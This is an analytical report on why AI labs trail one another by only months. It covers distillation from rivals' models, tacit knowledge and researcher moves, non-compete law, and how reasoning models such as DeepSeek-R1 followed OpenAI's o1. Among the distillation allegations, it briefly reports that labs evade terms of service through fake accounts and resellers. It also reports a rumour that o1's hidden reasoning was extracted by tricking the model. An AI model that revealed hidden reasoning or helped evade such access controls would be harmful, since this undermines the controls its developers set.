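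The claim about Moonshot fits the timing better, but it also has limits. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out less than six weeks after Fable 5. A full training run takes longer than that, so Fable 5's answers could only have contributed to the last stages of training. Kimi K3 also scored about five points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap equivalent to more than four months of progress.

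Both accusers accept distillation itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it a legitimate and useful technique, and Anthropic says frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. They object to competitors doing it on a large scale, through fake accounts and resellers that evade regional restrictions and terms of service. But how much a student model learns doesn't depend on permission, and the accusers have an interest in how much people think it learns. Anthropic, for example, supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

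Independent evidence that labs train on rivals' outputs is limited. Some researchers compare the words that different models overuse and use the results to draw a family tree of the models. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The public web is full of text written by AI models, so a model could also pick up a rival's word choices without its lab intending it.

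### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether a lab with a tenth of a leading lab's compute could keep up by being more efficient. Such a lab could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the smaller lab much more than it helped the leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs will out-invent OpenAI and Google, because those two developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A richer lab can test more ideas, and experiments take up most of the compute at AI labs. It can also pay more, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Still, a shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs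 while answering, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A poorer lab can also take more risks on unusual ideas, because a failed run costs it less.

Rich and poor labs both benefit from copying methods. A rich lab can read about GRPO as easily as a poor lab can study o1, and it can inspect any open-weight model that a poorer rival releases. Researchers also move in both directions. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply take working methods from the frontier. Economists have found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this finding isn't directly comparable, but the finding hardly suggests an effect large enough to replace 90% of a lab's compute.

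Distillation helps the follower more clearly. Distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA, and by a factor in the hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such large savings on single tests and looks for models that kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so the benefit from distillation was at most sixfold. In another example, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

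Epoch AI's tentative conclusion is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times over but probably doesn't close it. The lag formula gives a sense of what that would mean. If distillation makes a follower *k* times as efficient without helping the leader, the lag becomes

lag = ln(*r*/*k*) / ln(*g* × *s*)

With a tenfold compute gap (*r* = 10), fivefold yearly growth in compute (*g* = 5) and 3.5-fold yearly shared algorithmic progress (*s* = 3.5), the lag without distillation is about ten months. If *k* is 3, the lag falls to five months. A *k* of only about 2 is enough to produce the average Chinese lag of seven months. Estimates of shared progress range from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year, which would put the *k* needed for that lag anywhere from 1 to 3.

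Epoch AI's estimate of the benefit from distillation is large enough to explain why Chinese models are closer to the leading models than their compute alone would suggest. The estimate doesn't prove that distillation is the reason, because better research would change the formula's result in the same way.

### Why distillation helps followers more than leaders

Distillation helps a lab most when its model is well behind the one it learns from. Suppose it closes 60% of the gap between a lab's model and the best public one. A lab 10 points behind on Epoch AI's index would gain 6 points, or about five months of progress, while a lab one point behind would gain 0.6 points, or about 16 days. The leading lab would gain nothing overall, though it might still learn from a rival that was better at a particular task.

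Distillation also can't explain how labs overtake each other, because a model trained only to imitate another doesn't normally surpass it. Epoch AI cites Lambert's argument that strong reasoning across many environments typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error. Even if distillation gave a follower a good start, it would probably have to build the same training environments as the leaders.

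Leading labs also have better models to distil from than any their rivals sell. A frontier lab can train a large model, keep it private and distil it into the products it releases, with full access to the large model's probabilities and reasoning. Outsiders get only the weaker public version, and often can't see its full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from its answers, which Moonshot wouldn't have needed to do if the original reasoning had been available.

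A lab can't begin distilling a rival's model until it has access to that model, so distillation can't explain models that were already nearly finished when the rival launched its own. A lab can prevent or limit distillation by keeping a model private or selling it only to selected customers, but once it announces the model, competitors can act on the news that it exists.

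## What moves between labs with people

Much of what a lab's staff know does not appear in its papers or products. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. A rival can get this knowledge by hiring those people or, to some extent, by talking to them. Hiring can help explain lags of several months, but hiring someone after a model launch cannot explain a competing launch a few weeks later.

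### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The Hungarian-born chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-20th century. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his summary that "we can know more than we can tell." Riding a bicycle is a common example, because most riders can't explain how they stay upright and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Polanyi also had a political motive, as he opposed state planning of science and argued that only practising scientists had the knowledge to run it.

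In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge spreads by following laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, had one working in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

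In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed people there and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had unpublished reports to work from. A scientist at Origin told him that a published article always shows that you have done something, but never gives enough detail for anyone else to repeat it.

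The laboratories learned from others that already had a working laser. Collins mapped 12 such links. Four involved somebody working at the source laboratory for a time, and the other eight relied on visits and phone calls. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and failed both times.

Some scientists held information back by answering visitors' questions without volunteering anything. But the laser builders often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory couldn't make the electrodes. A third filed them roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

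Collins acknowledges that the field he chose, which was new and hands-on, probably suited his argument unusually well. Written accounts also improved. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, though its first step was to phone the authors. Collins adds in a footnote that the leading British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin on the second, more complicated design. He mentions this as a sign that people could reinvent the laser without the literature. Strong laboratories may therefore have needed less help than weak ones.

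Western scientists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire keeps vibrating. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Copies that took longer than the original

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to far better-funded projects. If written instructions were enough, a country with the plans for an atomic bomb should be able to build one faster than the country that invented it.

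Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists tried to copy it, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had people as well as plans, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them wrote a manual from memory. It still needed five years and changed the design along the way. The table uses dates from a later version of the study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

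| Country | First atomic test | Years from start of programme | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

The time each country took to build its first bomb is hard to interpret because it includes the time needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and most of these countries had fewer resources than the United States. The American physicists had also expected bomb design to be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because of practical engineering problems.

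The main objection is that later builders needed less help than the first. As far as anyone knows, every later country's first test succeeded. Later builders knew that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked, so they could pursue fewer at once. They could also buy equipment that the Americans had needed to invent. Three of the four countries that followed the United States also moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than it had, which supports the objection.

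MacKenzie and Spinardi accept these points but doubt that they remove the need for skill. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs from Western companies and still had no bomb by 1991. Its biggest weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its main reactor project. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures.

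Dennis also points out that equipment can replace skills. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. So the tacit knowledge that a rival lacks can shrink even if nobody changes jobs.

### What is tacit about training a model

Employees who move to a competitor can take their general skills and experience, but they can't legally take the code, data and settings used to train a model. Tacit knowledge therefore matters in training a model, as it does in building a laser, even though anyone who has the files can copy them exactly. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes the most sought-after researchers as offering judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments.

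Part of that experience is knowing which experiments failed. Labs rarely publish these, so their rivals may repeat them. Suppose a lab spends 70% of its compute on experiments and 30% on its final training run. If a new colleague's warnings let it skip a tenth of the experiments, it can move 7% of its total compute to the final run, making that run 23% larger. If compute grows fivefold a year and shared efficiency grows 3.5-fold, as in the earlier examples, the larger run would reduce the lab's lag by just under four weeks. A new technique that doubled efficiency would reduce it by about three months.

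Keeping a large run stable also takes experience. During training, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, and engineers have to decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model reported about 20 such jumps in the largest run. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. This worked, though the team, like the laser builders, couldn't fully explain why. The skipped text alone didn't cause the jumps, because training on it from a different checkpoint didn't produce one.

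Judging which ideas to try at full scale may be the hardest skill to pass on, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one and a lab can afford only a few very large runs. For comparison, according to Dennis, American nuclear weapons laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. Large AI models are much newer, so few people can have had ten years of practice with them.

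Some of this knowledge is protected only by secrecy. Anyone who knows that a certain method failed can say so in one sentence, and a competent listener can use that information the next day. Judgement and skill at rescuing a training run take much longer to pass on, probably through months of working together. Many of a lab's most valuable facts could be easy to share in one sentence, and if so, they could spread to other labs faster than its staff do.

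Since labs can't reliably repeat even their own best results, hiring one of their researchers won't guarantee those results either.

### Friends, interviews and suppliers

Collins found that personal relationships helped decide who learned from whom. Six of his 12 links grew out of earlier exchanges of information, five involved a direct or indirect acquaintance, and only one started with a letter to strangers. One link began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory.

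AI researchers have similar ties. A June 2025 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, reported that researchers from rival labs had lived in the same group houses in San Francisco and discussed papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. One person called what the top researchers know "tribal knowledge" that outsiders could hardly replicate. If members of this small circle live together, they probably share some of that knowledge across labs.

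Ideas are very hard to trace back through conversations like these. Collins quotes a physicist who said that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. An AI researcher could sincerely claim to have discovered something independently after hearing the main point at a party. Casual acquaintances may matter more than close friends. Collins cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that these weak ties carry ideas further, because close friends tend to know the same people.

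Job interviews can also reveal information, even if nobody gets hired. According to the same Wall Street Journal excerpt, many of the researchers Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was trying to recruit were happy to visit him at home, and they privately traded gossip about the company's chances.

Business relationships connect the labs too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that frontier AI companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same cloud providers. An investor or data contractor that works with several labs could notice when they all start asking for the same thing. The labs' retreat from Scale AI showed that they fear such leaks, but there is little public evidence of how much investors or contractors pass on.

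### How many people move

People often move between labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Most of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined one of three direct competitors: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

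Google DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, down from 12 in 2023. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company was expanding, because a company that doubles its staff in a year will have a high ratio even if people leave at a normal rate.

Earlier data also showed people moving mostly in one direction. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that OpenAI had kept only 67% of the people it had hired over the previous two years.

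Some of the moves involved very senior people. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini and co-author of the transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Within two days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was going to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Researchers also returned to labs they had left. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, went back to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

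Secrecy may encourage people to leave. Google DeepMind's hiring position worsened while it tightened its rules on publication, and Zeki's researchers think the stricter rules may have made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If so, rules meant to keep knowledge from rivals also helped some of it reach them. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including higher pay, low morale and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public.

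*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers from other firms made 56% of such hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the most central firms in the network changed often. In the United States, about 73% of the firms in the most central 10% for AI work stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other work.

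This is consistent with a few companies competing for the same people and none staying ahead. But the study includes AI jobs at firms such as Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, and it ends before most of the current race. It also doesn't measure knowledge. Firms that became more central went on to have higher market values, which could mean that recruits brought useful know-how or that workers recognised promising companies before investors did.

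### What the law can prevent

California has voided most non-compete clauses since 1872, so an employee of a lab there can usually resign and start at a competitor the next day. Since 2024 the rule has also covered contracts signed in other states. Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts can enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable. The company has reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries.

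If a rival with equal compute could learn new methods only from former employees, the lag formula implies that a six-month clause would keep it about two and a half months behind, and a twelve-month clause about five. The real effect is probably much smaller, because methods also spread in other ways, including through researchers who talk to friends while waiting out a clause.

Trade-secret law applies in California too, but it protects particular confidential information and doesn't stop people from using their general skills. It can be hard to show that a new employer did anything wrong. xAI sued OpenAI over former employees, including the engineer Xuechen Li. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).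 xAI can't file an amended complaint, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling was about whether xAI had plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI, so it doesn't establish that no useful knowledge moved.

Apple has made a larger accusation, described in Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, but it concerns consumer hardware, not model training. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple says OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If that is right, a company can learn secrets from people before it hires them. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

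### Whether the timing fits

A new employee has to settle in, persuade colleagues to try an idea, test it and then wait for a training run, which can take months. So a researcher who changes labs on the day of a launch can't be the reason the new lab releases a matching model a few weeks later.

The calculation changes if the researcher leaves early in a project. Suppose one lab takes *T* months to develop a new method. An employee leaves after *m* months and needs *w* months to get started at a rival, which then takes *T*′ months to finish. The rival's lag is

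lag = *m* + *w* + *T*′ − *T*

Suppose the first lab needs 12 months to develop a capability. An employee leaves after 3 months and starts work at a rival 3 months later. The rival finishes 7 months after that, because it can skip some dead ends, so it is only one month behind the first lab. A six-month non-compete would raise the lag to seven months. If the employee had left on launch day, the lag would have been ten months even without a non-compete.

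A conversation removes most of the delay. If the employee had stayed but told a friend at the other lab about the idea after 3 months, and that lab had then needed 9 months because it had less help, both labs would have finished at the same time. Conversation can therefore explain lags of weeks, but a recent hire can't. Collins's study makes this more plausible, since eight of his 12 links involved no long-term move. However, many of the laser builders needed several visits and calls before their lasers worked.

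The timing rules out some popular explanations. Shazeer moved to OpenAI less than three months before GPT-6 Astra, so he could have affected only the last stages of that model, if any. OpenAI's catching up with Claude Fable 5 within about three months is also hard to explain by hiring, because far more people were moving to Anthropic than leaving it. Even so, one well-informed person might be enough, because someone who changes jobs brings knowledge to the new employer without taking it away from the old one.

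Chinese labs are a stronger counterexample. Kahn and Goldman point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models without competing for the same pool of people as the American labs. Hiring from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore doesn't seem necessary for a lab to get within about five months of the frontier, though it may still help explain how some American labs got closer.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

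Meta's hiring in 2025 was a rough test of what happens when a company recruits many experienced researchers at once. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, disappointed many users and didn't include a reasoning model. That summer Meta set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited several people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who became the group's chief scientist.

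The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after it started. By August its best model, Muse Spark 1.2, was still six to eight months behind the frontier. After 13 months, Meta had become competitive again but hadn't caught up with OpenAI, even though it was one of the richest companies developing AI.

Suppose the recruits had brought all of OpenAI's methods to Meta in July 2025, and Meta had matched OpenAI's compute but learned nothing new afterward. By August 2026 Meta's methods would have been 13 months old and, according to the lag formula, its models would have been about 5.7 months behind. Its actual lag was at least that long, even though it surely learned new methods during the year. Either the recruits couldn't reproduce everything they had known at OpenAI, or Meta fell behind for other reasons, such as using less compute for its training runs.

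The recruits had to work with new colleagues, software and data, and several soon left, some for OpenAI. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and on teams that work together for long periods. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly found that weapons designers' judgement was partly collective, because senior colleagues reviewed each proposal. A company that hires ten people from a team of several hundred gets only part of what the team knew.

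We don't know how Meta would have done without the people it hired. It could have improved by spending more on compute, studying public models or following the same research trends as other labs. The Chinese labs reached similar scores without a comparable hiring campaign, which suggests Meta might have got fairly close anyway.

Experienced people aren't enough by themselves either. Thinking Machines hired 20 people from OpenAI before it announced itself in February 2025, and later raised about $2 billion. By January 2026 its only product was a tool for adjusting other developers' models. Kahn and Goldman suggest startups like this may struggle to get enough chips, and a former OpenAI researcher told them the lack of a clear product plan had frustrated some staff.

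## How reasoning models spread, 2024 to 2025

Reasoning models are the best case for testing all four explanations on a single advance. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, at least five other companies released their own within six months, and one of them, DeepSeek, published much of its method. The evidence suggests that several labs were already close to building their own. They learned from OpenAI's launch that the approach was worth a serious effort, then worked out many of the details themselves.

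### The order of events

| Date | Paper or release | Time from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek's paper on GRPO, a training method | 7 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 days |
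| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 days |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 days |

DeepSeek's lag depends on the starting point. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and that the unreleased full version of o1 solved 74.4%. DeepSeek reported beating o1-preview's score 69 days later. R1 passed the full version's score, with 79.8%, 130 days after the post but only 46 days after OpenAI released the full version. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had also announced o3, its next reasoning model.

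### How the training works

DeepSeek's method needs questions with answers that a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The model writes many answers to each question, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes answers like those more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepSeek's version of this training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

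Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO gives answer *i* a score called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Here *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, *m* is the average reward of the 16 answers, and *s* is their standard deviation. If four answers are correct, each gets about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect.

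Training then adjusts the model to increase the average of this quantity over the 16 answers:

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*

- ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model gives to answer *i*, divided by its probability before the adjustment.
- clip(ρᵢ) is the same ratio held within fixed limits, so the model gains nothing from making a good answer much more likely in a single step.
- *D* measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

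An older method called PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A model that has a chance *p* of solving a question has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^16 chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. That is 93% when *p* is 15.6%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and less than 2% when *p* is 0.1%. So the method works only with a model that can already solve some of the problems.

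### What R1-Zero could do

DeepSeek tried the simplest form of the method to train a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the full o1's September score. It was still well behind o1 in competitive programming, with a rating of 1,444 against 1,843. During training, its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

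The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the final AIME score as 77.9%. The test has only 30 problems, so the two versions' scores differ by about two problems. The problems had been public since early 2024, and V3-Base's training data could have included solutions to them. But the model started at 15.6%, so it can't simply have been reproducing those solutions.

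R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, as it had for R1-Zero.

### What DeepSeek could have found by itself

On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so he was well placed to judge whether the ideas matched, and he claimed a match for only some of the core ideas. He was likely to know much less about how DeepSeek had arrived at them.

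The GRPO paper is better evidence of independence because it came out seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek already had the algorithm by then, and several people who later built R1 were working on mathematical reasoning. But reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on the MATH benchmark only modestly, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Shao and colleagues also found that training made the model choose correct answers more often without enabling it to solve many new problems. A lab that had seen only these results would have had little reason to expect a jump from 15.6% to 71.0%.

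Between that paper and R1-Zero, DeepSeek moved to a far stronger base model and replaced a trained reward model, which judges answers and can be fooled, with simple rules for checking them. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewarding only the final answer leads a model to reason at length. It doesn't date their experiment, but if they did it before 12 September 2024, DeepSeek discovered the central idea without knowing that OpenAI had succeeded.

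DeepSeek's failed experiments also suggest that it did its own research. The preprint describes unsuccessful attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning and to use tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations, as AlphaGo did in Go. If OpenAI had already found that these methods didn't work, a lab with inside information about o1 could have skipped them.

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method at Moonshot, reinforcement learning without tree search, step-by-step rewards or a second model to predict the reward, and reports 77.5% on AIME. Moonshot and DeepSeek released their models on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's finished system. But Moonshot could have read in DeepSeek's 2024 paper that the reward-predicting model was unnecessary. The method is also simple, so two labs are more likely to choose it separately.

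### What everyone could already see

Public research had pointed towards reasoning models for years. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and other groups later tried rewarding models for correct steps or answers. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo as a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Anthropic had Claude write some hidden reasoning before o1 came out, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

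Rivals also had early hints about OpenAI's work. The press reported on a project called Q* in November 2023, and it later leaked again under the name Strawberry. Even DeepSeek's February paper came out after the first rumours, although the work behind it was probably well under way when they appeared.

This shared background explains why so many labs could respond, but not why none released a comparable model before OpenAI. Some of the ideas were two years old by September 2024. In Merton's terms, the knowledge had accumulated and many researchers were looking at the problem. The missing prerequisite may have been a strong enough base model. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-32B, the resulting model scored only 47% on AIME, compared with 71% for R1-Zero.

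### What OpenAI's launch gave away

In its launch post, OpenAI said that o1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. It included graphs showing that scores rose steadily with more training and with more time to think, and several examples of o1-preview's full reasoning. OpenAI didn't describe the algorithm, the training questions or the rewards, but rivals learned that the approach worked, which stage of training to invest in and that more investment would probably bring further gains.

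Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that this proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting" for DeepSeek. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes his view that o1 prompted companies to set up teams to replicate it, and that replication probably takes a few months once a lab has the idea. He also thought technical details had leaked through conversations at parties in San Francisco, but he didn't name any that DeepSeek had learned this way.

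The timing supports Hendrycks's main point. No rival released a comparable model during the years when the ideas were public but unproven, and five did in the six months after o1-preview. If shared research and better base models had been enough, at least one rival might have released such a model before OpenAI. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI had worked on the problem for years and may have been the first of several labs to finish.

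News of o1 alone can't explain why some labs followed faster than others. They all heard it on the same day, but their first reasoning models came out between 69 and 165 days later. Meta also had the news, and in January 2025 it could read DeepSeek's paper and download R1. According to Second Thoughts, Meta set up several groups to study DeepSeek's models, but it still had no reasoning model to release with Llama 4 in April.

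### Whether R1 used OpenAI's outputs

In the same week as Chen's remark, news reports said OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Second Thoughts also mentions a rumour that DeepSeek had obtained o1's raw reasoning, but calls it unsubstantiated. OpenAI hid that reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, so an outsider would have had to trick the model into revealing it.

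DeepSeek denied to *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples. Other labs' replications can't rule out copying, but he thought they showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

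DeepSeek's results at each stage of training help to narrow the question. The table shows scores on AIME 2024 from Guo and colleagues.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Text prediction | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus reinforcement learning only | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base plus a few thousand examples of reasoning | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
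| R1 | Further examples and reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

A few thousand examples were enough to raise the score from 15.6% to 59.0%, so their source matters. The January preprint says that DeepSeek obtained some by "directly prompting models" to write detailed answers, but it does not name the models. The revised version says that they came from R1-Zero, and that human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote them. Both accounts could be true, but the first does not rule out the use of another company's model.

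R1-Zero is the best evidence against the accusation that DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's outputs to build R1. It was trained without the example answers used to prepare R1, yet it scored within two points of R1 in mathematics. Even if some of those examples came from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek had another way to reach nearly the same level. OpenAI's outputs could have mattered more for writing and general conversation, where R1 was far better than R1-Zero.

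Text from OpenAI's models could also have reached R1-Zero indirectly. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though it says it didn't include them on purpose. These answers may have made V3-Base better at guessing, and reinforcement learning depends on good guesses. But o1 was new and its reasoning was hidden, so most of this text probably came from older models. Google and Meta could collect the same pages, so this text doesn't explain why DeepSeek was faster.

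Distillation also explains little about the other labs that followed OpenAI. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that Google or Anthropic needed o1's outputs to build their first reasoning models.

### Why well-staffed rivals took months

Computing time wasn't the main obstacle to training a reasoning model. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. R1-Zero's training took 198 hours, a little over eight days, on 512 chips. Google could have afforded hundreds of such runs.

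Most of the work came before the final training run. A lab had to build software to generate and check millions of long answers, test its method on smaller models and collect suitable questions. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It had also been developing its algorithm in public since February, which may be why it was the first to follow OpenAI.

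Some rivals may have had reasoning models well before they released them. Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost every leading lab had an internal model at o1's level by January 2025. He pointed out that waiting another month or two would give them a better model at a lower cost. Second Thoughts suggests that large companies wanted a more polished product, and that Anthropic may have lacked the servers to run a model that writes thousands of extra tokens per answer. If so, Anthropic's 165 days overstate how long it took to develop the ability. But these are outsiders' guesses, and the companies have not published the dates.

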